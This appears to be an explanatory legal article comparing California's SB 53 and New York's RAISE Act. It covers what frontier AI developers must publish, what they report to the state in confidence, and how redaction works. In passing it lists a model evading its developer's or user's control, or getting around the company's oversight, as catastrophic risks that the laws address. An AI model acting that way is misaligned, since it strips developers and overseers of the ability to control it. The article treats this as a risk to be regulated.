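# What frontier AI developers must publish and what they report in confidence under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

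## The two laws and their two channels of disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies building the most powerful AI models to disclose how they handle the risk of a catastrophe. Under both laws, a large developer writes and publishes its own safety rules and faces a civil penalty if it breaks them. Neither law sets a safety test that a model must pass before release. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

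Under both laws, developers publish some documents on their own websites and send other reports to a state office in confidence. The public cannot obtain those reports through public records requests.

What a large developer must publish depends largely on whether it releases the model. Suppose its tests show that a new model could give expert help with a biological weapon. If the company releases the model, even with added safeguards, it must publish a summary of that assessment no later than the day of release. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it does not have to publish this summary, and any assessment it makes of the danger from that internal use goes only to state officials, in summary form. If the model later causes a catastrophe, the company must report the incident to the state, but neither law requires it to tell the public.

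Four documents carry most of this information.

| Document | Who owes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk) | Large frontier developers | Anyone |
| Transparency report (published with each new model) | All frontier developers | Anyone |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | State officials |
| Internal-use summary (risks from the company's own use of its models) | Large frontier developers | State officials |

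In California, the officials work in the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. In New York, they will work in a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Either office may share incident reports with other parts of government, but only New York's law expressly allows this for internal-use summaries.

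In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers linked public information to trust, accountability and competition, and incident reports to the authorities' need to hear promptly about emerging dangers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the state trusts AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. On this account, the law mainly produces evidence that later lawmakers can use to decide whether stricter rules are needed.

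### Who the laws cover

The two laws use the same pair of thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer, so the duties can apply before a model is finished.

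A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. Until then, it must publish a shorter transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a framework or send the state internal-use summaries.

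Most businesses that use AI fall outside both laws. A bank or hospital that licenses a frontier model is not covered, because it has not trained one. A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not covered either, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the fine-tuning company itself has used or intends to use. The rule that counts the original training run leaves some room for argument, however.

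California publishes no official list of the companies it considers covered. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, plus "a handful of others". SpaceX's AI arm is probably covered too. Advocacy groups sued it alongside the other four in San Francisco in November 2026 to halt work on new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. The suit rests on California's unfair competition law, so it is evidence of which companies lead the field and only indirect evidence of which ones cross the thresholds.

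Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model crosses the computing threshold, because developers often keep their training figures private. The drafters of SB 53 seem to have anticipated this. They directed California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. The legislature would have to enact any changes. Singer and colleagues still list which companies to cover among the open questions of implementation.

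New York will make large frontier developers easier to identify. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, requires each of them to file a disclosure statement with the New York office, which must publish a list of those that have filed. The bill limits the Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which in practice should include any widely available chatbot. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

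### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All four documents revolve around one defined term. The wording in California's statute and in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which reproduces the New York definitions, is the same in all but minor details. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing it, storing it, using it or deploying it) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

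- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet both parts of the definition, the scale of harm and the type of conduct. Some summaries present these as alternatives, including the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, which lists the death toll, weapons assistance and loss of control as separate items joined by "or". That reading would make the law much broader than it is.

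As written, the definition excludes much that people might call catastrophic. Two thousand AI-run frauds costing $1 million each would total $2 billion, but they would probably count as separate incidents, each far below the threshold. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is overseeing the model, so the attack falls outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage it does. Slow harms, such as job losses or the erosion of trust in elections, do not come from a single incident of a listed kind.

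The statutes also exclude some risks. A developer need not count the risk from information its model gives out if people could already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which matters for military and intelligence uses, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so a market panic after an AI accident would not by itself bring the accident over the billion-dollar threshold.

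These limits apply to both the framework a developer publishes and the summaries it sends in confidence, which must cover catastrophic risks in this sense. Critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state, are defined partly in terms of catastrophic risk. Dangers outside this definition appear in a company's documents only if the company chooses to include them.

### How a public-records law works

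Reports made in confidence need a special rule to stay confidential, because American states presume that government records are open. Under a public-records law, such as the California Public Records Act or New York's Freedom of Information Law, anyone can request documents a government agency holds, generally without explaining why. The agency must hand them over unless an exemption applies, typically to protect personal privacy, police investigations or trade secrets. If the agency refuses, the requester can go to court, where the agency must justify its refusal.

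Public records laws apply to government agencies, not private companies, so a records request cannot reach a test result that exists only on a developer's own servers. Once the developer sends that result to OES, it becomes a document held by the state, and without an exemption a reporter, a competitor or a foreign government's lawyer could request it. General exemptions might protect parts of it, but the company could not be sure in advance, and officials would have to justify withholding each document separately.

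Both laws exempt incident reports and reports on internal use from state public-records laws. California's constitution lets lawmakers limit public access to government records only if they also adopt findings that identify the interest at stake and explain why it needs protection, so SB 53 ends with such findings. Published documents, such as the frameworks on companies' websites, need no exemption because they are already public.

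### How the laws came about, and where they stand

SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to put safety protocols in place before training began, to undergo annual independent audits and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach grounded in evidence about how AI systems were developing. The report of an expert working group then shaped a narrower bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom signed as SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 53 still requires incident reports but gives developers 15 days to file them, and it drops the shutdown and audit requirements.

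Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date because New York amended it after the legislature first passed it. The version passed in June 2025 was quite unlike SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, it defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million on computing, prohibited the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

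The amendment replaced the entire June 2025 version with a text that takes most of its wording from SB 53. It removed the ban on deployment, adopted California's thresholds, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Some differences from SB 53 remained, notably a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The amendment also moved the Act's starting date from the ninetieth day after it became law to 1 January 2027.

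Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. That law goes further than the other two by introducing annual independent audits of developers' compliance, beginning in 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law.

As of late November 2026, SB 53 is in force and the RAISE Act is about five weeks from taking effect. Some of SB 53's duties for state agencies, including the first annual summary of incident reports, also do not begin until January 2027. California's 2026 session produced two related laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as creating a state-recognised framework for auditing AI. The session appears to have left SB 53's disclosure rules unchanged.

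California's rules may soon change. On 18 November, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended widening incident reporting, cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The following Monday, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

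## What developers must publish

The laws require two public documents, a frontier AI framework and a transparency report. California's publication requirements are in section 22757.12, which SB 53 added to the Business and Professions Code. New York's are in section 1421 of its General Business Law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, which the site last checked on 24 October 2026, shows no change to the text since April.

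### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework, post it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to cover the same ten subjects in both states:

1. how the company builds national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks a model against them;
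3. the safeguards it applies in response to those checks;
4. how it reviews the test results and the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of outside parties to assess the risks and to judge whether the safeguards work;
6. how and when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
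7. its security measures to stop insiders or outsiders from altering or taking the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it);
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures its staff follow these processes;
10. how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

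Neither law dictates what a company must write under these headings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards and only requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside evaluators could say so and still comply.

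Developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, as saying in July 2025 that after publishing their protocols, developers "will have to follow them". In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that publishes none, $1 million per violation.

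This arrangement also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named virology test until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards. Another promises to apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk. If both release a dangerous model in a hurry, the attorney general could prove a violation far more easily against the first company.

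Companies also have some freedom to decide which risks count as catastrophic. A risk must be "foreseeable" and "material" to qualify. Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that those words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. He considered this sensible because it lets them focus on realistic outcomes.

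### "Approaches" in California, "in detail" in New York

The two laws require different levels of detail on the ten subjects. In California, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each one, while in New York, under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

California's wording was once closer to New York's. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects every version of the bill, shows that until 5 September 2025 a large developer would have had to describe its rules "in specific detail". That version was also more specific about which subjects to cover. A developer would have had to state what it would do if a model reached each of its danger thresholds, how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments, and whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it controlled.

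The amendment of 5 September removed these items along with the words "specific detail". Under the enacted text, a company can describe its approach to testing without giving enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It can also say it has a process for responding to incidents without saying whether that process includes a shutdown.

The amendment followed industry objections. The committee's September analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked lawmakers for changing the level of detail required but still opposed the bill unless they amended it further. The groups' main worry about disclosure was that detailed documents could expose trade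 secrets or help attackers. They preferred a law that required no sensitive information at all to one that made companies justify leaving it out.

The September amendment also tightened parts of the bill. It added industry standards and internal governance to the list of subjects, required a yearly review of the framework, and extended a basic reporting duty to smaller developers.

It is unclear whether New York's two extra words will matter. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the Cybersecurity Law Report before the New York amendment passed that frameworks "may not look any different" without them. He may be right, because a company that has already written a thorough framework for California has little to add. But New York's attorney general will be able to argue that a thin framework breaks the law for that reason alone, which would be harder to argue in California.

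New York's regulators also have more power to settle the question. According to IRMI, a publisher of reference material on insurance and risk, the New York office can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the Act, so it could presumably spell out what "in detail" means for each subject. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the content of frameworks. If companies publish a single framework for both states, as seems likely, a New York rule could also give Californians more detail. Bradford Newman of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland expects the larger developers to build their compliance around the strictest law that applies to them.

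### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the review, so if it decides that nothing needs to change, the public may see no sign that a review took place.

When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law defines "material", sets a standard for the justification or requires a state official to approve the change. A company may therefore weaken a safeguard if it publicly discloses and explains the change. The duty to explain is the main restraint, since journalists, customers and lawmakers can compare the two versions and judge the reason given.

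The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so the public can learn of it only after a model has been released. Suppose that on 1 March a company raises the threshold at which it requires extra safeguards, and on 5 March it releases a model under the new threshold. The laws appear to let it publish the revised framework as late as 31 March, almost four weeks after the release. The company would have to publish its transparency report by 5 March, and a careful reader might detect the change from it, but neither law requires the report to point it out.

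Some lawyers think the 30-day period is short. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told the Cybersecurity Law Report that companies could find it "challenging".

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven basic items:

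- the address of its website;
- a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text, images or speech;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these items concerns danger, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could release a model as capable as any in the world and meet its duty with a single page that never mentions catastrophic risk. The trade groups that wrote to the committee similarly objected to setting duties by company size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that smaller entities can build influential and potentially risky models, and argued that the bill should base duties on the model's risk instead. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk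 in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

The short report is also hard to enforce. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes nothing faces no fine under that law. The Cybersecurity Law Report likewise describes New York's penalties for breaking its disclosure rules as applying to large developers.

In addition to the seven basic items, large developers must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

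The first summary covers only assessments made under the framework, so the framework partly determines what the report contains. If a company's framework calls for tests of biological and cyber risk, the report must summarise them, but the company has no clear duty to mention an experiment that staff run on their own initiative outside the framework. The company also has a large say in which updates need a report, because neither law defines "substantially modified" and the company describes in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies.

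Under both laws, a developer can publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, instead of a separate one. AI companies already publish these cards alongside new models to describe the models' abilities, limits and safety tests. The option fits the reason that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave for supporting the bill. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It warned that without them, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

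A system card satisfies the law only if it contains everything on the list, so a 200-page card that never mentions the role of outside evaluators would not comply. But neither law prescribes headings, a common set of tests or a standard scale for results, and a company may spread the required summaries throughout a long technical document.

SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and the committee's analysis warned that model cards vary so widely in depth that some models can appear safer than others when they are not. The statute falls short of the legislature's own standard because it makes reporting mandatory but does little to make the reports uniform. It only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice, and New York's act does not include that encouragement.

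### What a summary can leave out

The statutes require only summaries of risk assessment results, which gives large developers wide discretion. The Cybersecurity Law Report and the committee's September analysis both describe the report in places as including the results themselves.

Suppose a company runs a dozen tests of whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model outperforms human experts on three. The company could publish every score, explain how it ran each test and discuss the three troubling results. It could instead write only that it assessed biological risk, that the model stayed below the company's threshold and that one outside group took part. Both texts are summaries, but readers of the shorter one can't check its conclusion.

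Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given developers less discretion over what to publish. The committee's analysis for its hearing of 16 July 2025, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a report that would have covered how much access outside evaluators had, whether they were independent, and whether the company had limited what they could tell the public or the government. Amendments after the hearing added other items, including whether the model had reached a danger threshold. The table compares the text just before the September amendment with the version that became law.

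| Subject | Before 5 September 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | The results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Outside evaluators | Their time and access, their independence, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | A summary of how far they were involved |
| Danger thresholds | Whether the model had reached one, and what the company did about it | No separate item |
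| Decision to release | The company's reasoning and process, and the limits of its assessments | No separate item |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | A confidential summary for the state |

A company must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the enacted text no longer specifically requires it to say how much time and access they had. The company might choose to give those details. Without them, readers trying to judge a report can't tell whether an evaluator had full access for two months or restricted access for three days. The enacted text also no longer specifically requires the reasons for a release, so readers may learn that a company's tests raised concerns and that it released the model anyway, without learning how its managers weighed those concerns against the case for release.

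Developers may redact the published documents, for example to protect trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. Agarwal expects companies to redact frameworks more heavily than transparency reports.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

Officials do not check these documents before publication, so both laws try to make them reliable by penalising false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they have implemented their frameworks or whether they have complied with them.

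Neither law limits the ban on misleading statements to the two published documents, so it should also apply to a blog post, an interview or testimony to lawmakers. The ban also restricts how selectively a company can summarise. A developer has no general duty to reveal a bad result, but a summary that reports nine reassuring tests and omits a tenth that the model failed could be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. It is unclear how far a court would take this, because readers know that any summary omits something.

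An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tests a model carefully, states that the model cannot give useful help with nerve agents, and is proved wrong by a user a month later, the exception should protect the company. If the company had made the same claim without testing, its sincerity would probably not be enough, because the claim was not reasonable. An executive who made the claim knowing of a failed test could not rely on the exception.

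The exception was another of the September changes that the committee listed as narrowing the bill. A good argument for it is that knowledge of what AI models can do changes quickly, and a company that risked a penalty for every honest mistake would have reason to publish as little as the law allows. But a case may then depend on what employees knew and believed when they wrote a statement, which is difficult for anyone outside the company to find out.

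Detecting false statements is also a problem. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits of large developers from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before the bill passed. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and the statute does not provide for routine inspections by that office that might reveal false statements. The office will depend largely on outside researchers and employees to find them. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Agarwal noted that New York's amended Act has no whistleblower provision.

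### What developers need not publish

Neither law requires developers to publish the computing power used to train a model or to describe its training data. Developers also do not have to update a transparency report if they discover a new danger after release, unless they then deploy a substantially modified version of the model. The ban on misleading statements might stop a company from repeating a reassurance it now knows is wrong, but it does not clearly require the company to correct the report.

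The largest omission is models that a company does not release. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Both laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The release does not have to be public, so a company that sells access to a powerful model to ten banks must publish a report.

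Sharing a model with outsiders mainly to get help developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore let independent testers examine a model for months without publishing anything about it. Early access for selected customers can be hard to classify, because the company may be collecting feedback and selling a service at the same time. Whether it counts as deployment depends on which purpose is primary.

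When a developer uses a model only internally, the public can read the rules in its framework, but only state officials receive its findings about the model. According to the committee's September analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released. Neither law would require a company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists, even if the company had spent a year using it to write software and run research.

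## What developers may redact, and who can see the full text

Developers may redact parts of the documents they must publish. The redaction rules in section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1421(5) of New York's General Business Law are almost identical, and both let the developer make the initial decision about what to redact. Neither rule gives state officials a right to read the redacted text.

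### The redaction rule

Under both the California Legislature's text and Public.Law's copy of the New York section, a developer may make redactions that are necessary:

- to protect its trade secrets;
- to protect its cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with a federal or state law.

These grounds cover different material. A framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased model weights, and the company could redact the names of the systems that hold them because an attacker could use those names. A transparency report might quote the prompts that led a model to give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, and the company could remove those prompts for public safety. If a company tested its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with a federal laboratory, the results may be classified, and federal law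 would then forbid the company from publishing them.

A press release on the California State Senate's website from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, describes companies as disclosing their protocols and risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". The enacted law allows redaction for more reasons than that, but a company still can't redact a finding because it is embarrassing, might worry customers or could help someone sue. An early print of New York's RAISE bill, S. 6953-A, also allowed redaction to protect the privacy of employees and customers. The current Act does not include that ground, so a company that wants to remove a tester's name must point to a privacy law that requires it.

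The first ground covers only the developer's own trade secrets, but developers also hold other companies' secrets, such as licensed data or an outside evaluator's test questions, usually under non-disclosure agreements. Martinez (2025), in a post for the American University Business Law Review, suggests that a developer could redact these under the last ground by arguing that trade-secret law or the state law governing its contracts requires it to protect them. It is hard to know how much redaction that argument would justify, and a developer may breach its agreement by redacting too little or break the disclosure law by redacting too much. Many agreements allow disclosures that the law compels, but Martinez thinks this exception probably does not cover details that a developer includes by choice, and advises companies to rewrite their agreements to mention SB 53's disclosures specifically.

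A redaction must also be "necessary", a word that neither law defines. On an ordinary reading, it limits how much a company can remove as well as why, so a company that can protect a secret by cutting three sentences should not cut the whole page.

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It might write "two paragraphs on how we prompt the model in virology tests, removed for public safety". If the removed passage described an unrepaired flaw in the servers that store its model weights, the developer could say only that it had removed a passage for security reasons, because mentioning the flaw would show attackers where to look.

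The laws do not prescribe a form for these descriptions, and they don't require developers to mark where they removed text or indicate how much is missing. A company could argue that a single note at the front of a framework, explaining that it has removed technical details of its security measures, covers thirty separate cuts.

The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The laws do not specify when the five years begin, but the natural starting point is publication of the redacted document. On that reading, a company that published a redacted framework in January 2026 could discard the hidden text in January 2031, even if it still applied that framework to models in use.

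SB 53 separately exempts a developer from any of the law's duties that directly conflict with the developer's contract with a federal body. If a military contract barred a company from disclosing certain test results, the company could apparently omit them from its report without treating the omission as a redaction.

### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 uses the term "trade secrets" without defining it. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, referred to California's general definition in section 3426.1 of the Civil Code, and a court would very probably use that definition for SB 53 too. Under that section, information is a trade secret if it has actual or potential economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

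New York's courts have traditionally used an older test from the 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. That test protects information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not have it. The first version of the RAISE bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, instead included a definition close to the one in federal trade-secrets law. Under that definition, it also matters whether competitors could readily work the information out by proper means. With either test, a New York court would consider how secret the information was and what a competitor would gain from it.

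An unpublished evaluation method could plausibly qualify as a trade secret in both states. A company might spend a year writing several hundred laboratory problems and finding the prompts and software tools that get a model's best performance on them. A competitor that obtained the set would save that year, and could use the problems to train its own models as well as test them. If the company limits access to a few employees and requires outside testers to keep the set confidential, it has a good case for redacting the problems and prompts, but a much weaker case for redacting the fact that it tests models on laboratory problems, because most of its competitors do the same.

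A bare conclusion about risk, such as "the model can give expert-level help with making a nerve agent", plausibly fails the test. Disclosure might reduce the company's sales, but a competitor could do little with the sentence. The company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases the model, and by then competitors can test the model themselves. New York's traditional test is a further obstacle to trade secret protection, because the Restatement distinguishes trade secrets from information about single events in running a business, and the result of one assessment looks more like the latter.

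A company might reply that a conclusion like this reveals how far ahead its research is, which has at least potential value. It might also argue, on the public safety ground, that publishing it would let criminals know which model to use. The second argument has some force if the model's safeguards are weak. But both laws require large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments, and little of that duty would remain if they could redact the results themselves.

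Test scores fall in between. A score on a public test reveals nothing about the company's methods, but a detailed breakdown of scores on a private test may let a competitor infer its contents.

A company also can't claim trade secrecy for information it has already put on its own website. Large developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. A company that published a numerical danger threshold in one of them can change the threshold in its next framework, but it can't redact the old number as a trade secret.

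### Redacting a passage or leaving it out

A developer has to mark a redaction but not an omission from a summary. Two companies might each record internally that their new model outscored most of the human virologists who took the same test. The first describes the test in its transparency report and blacks out the score. It needs a permitted ground for the redaction, must describe and justify it, and must keep the score for five years. Its readers know that a score exists and can ask for it. The second company writes that it assessed biological risk under its framework and found the risk acceptable with safeguards in place. The redaction rule does not apply because the company removed nothing from its published document, and its readers may never learn that there was a score.

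The rule therefore puts a burden on the company that shows readers where the gaps are. A developer can avoid explaining its redactions by writing a shorter summary. This also avoids the problem of other companies' secrets, since a developer that leaves an evaluator's test questions out of its summary does not need to redact them.

A large developer can't leave out a whole assessment because the outcome was bad, since it must still summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. The second company might break the ban on misleading statements if the virology score it omitted would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the risk. Proving that would be harder than challenging a redaction, because an outsider would first have to discover that the score existed.

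Frameworks are a little different because the laws do not describe them as summaries. California's law uses the word "approaches", which leaves companies plenty of room to omit details. New York's law uses the words "in detail", so omitting a detail might break the law unless the company redacts it properly. A paragraph on security that is complete under California's law could therefore contain an unmarked omission under New York's, which gives companies that publish one framework for both states a reason to mark their cuts.

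Developers must keep the information they redact, but neither current law requires them to keep records of results they omit. If an investigator suspects in 2029 that a 2027 summary left out a bad result, the record of that test may no longer exist. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, set out in the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

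### Who checks a redaction

Nobody in government checks redactions before a developer publishes the document, and neither law requires the developer to send the state an unredacted copy. In California, OES has no role in reviewing frameworks or transparency reports.

Officials can try to obtain redacted text after a developer publishes a document. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", a phrase New York's penalty clause also uses, and a document with unjustified redactions should not count as compliant. The attorney general of either state could therefore sue over a redaction and demand the hidden text as evidence. The company would probably ask the court to keep the text out of the public file, and the judge could read it privately to decide whether the redaction was necessary.

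California's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating possible violations of state law, and New York's has a similar power over businesses suspected of repeated or persistent illegality. These general investigative powers predate the AI laws. They require a reason to investigate, and a company can contest a subpoena in court, so they are a poor substitute for routine review.

The reason could be a suspicious label, for instance if a company cites cybersecurity for removing a passage that seems from the surrounding text to be about test results. It could also be a mismatch between two documents, or a report from an employee, since SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general. Federal law, as Martinez notes, also gives immunity from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate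 a suspected violation of law. An employee who believes the company is hiding a bad result behind a false trade-secret claim could therefore show the hidden passage to an official.

A cautious lawyer who is unsure whether a company may redact a paragraph will usually advise redacting it, because a published trade secret is lost for good and the penalties are small relative to revenue. The penalty applies to the failure to publish a compliant document, which suggests one violation per document however many improper redactions it contains. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

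### What New York's office could demand

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, the New York office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. One listed example is a requirement that developers send the office their frontier AI frameworks.

The section does not specify whether the office could insist on unredacted frameworks, but there is a good argument that it could. The redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes. Martinez reads California's identical rule as giving no right to redact what a developer sends only to the government, and by that reading a New York developer could not redact a framework that it sent to the office. The definition of a framework also supports this, because it refers to a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which may differ from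 the copy on its website. A company would answer that section 1421 treats the framework as a document for publication, redactions included, and that lawmakers could have expressly required the full text if they wanted the office to have it.

An unredacted framework held by the office would also need protection from public-records requests. The Act's exemptions cover incident reports and internal-use summaries, so a framework might have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. The office could avoid some of these problems by inspecting frameworks at the company's premises instead of collecting them. Instead of seeking the full text, it could also require a standard list of redactions, with the subject and length of each redaction and the grounds for it. This would at least let readers compare companies.

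### Laws that give officials more

Other laws and proposals differ in the access they give officials. The table shows what each one expressly entitles officials to see, leaving aside general powers of investigation.

| Law or proposal | Unredacted text open to officials | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | In force |
| RAISE Act | None, unless the New York office requires it by rule | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
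| SB 1047 | Safety protocol and audit report, on request | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| June 2025 version of the RAISE Act | Safety protocol, on request, minus anything federal law requires the developer to withhold | New York replaced it in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None, although private auditors see the full documents | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety frameworks and model reports | Voluntary |
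| New York S. 10373 | The report of an outside verifier, on request | Proposed |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have published a redacted safety protocol, the counterpart of today's framework, and sent the same redacted copy to the attorney general. The attorney general could have asked for the unredacted protocol, which would have been exempt from public-records requests. The developer would have kept the full text for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The bill's redaction clause was less favorable to the public than SB 53's, because it did not require companies to explain their redactions and used a looser test, "reasonably necessary".

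As first introduced, New York's RAISE bill gave the attorney general access to the entire unredacted protocol on request. The June 2025 version extended access to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services but let developers withhold whatever federal law required them to. Both offices could still have seen trade secrets. The March 2026 amendment adopted California's redaction rule and removed the right of access. Legal research websites still carry the June 2025 text, and readers who rely on it will wrongly conclude that New York officials can see the full protocol on request.

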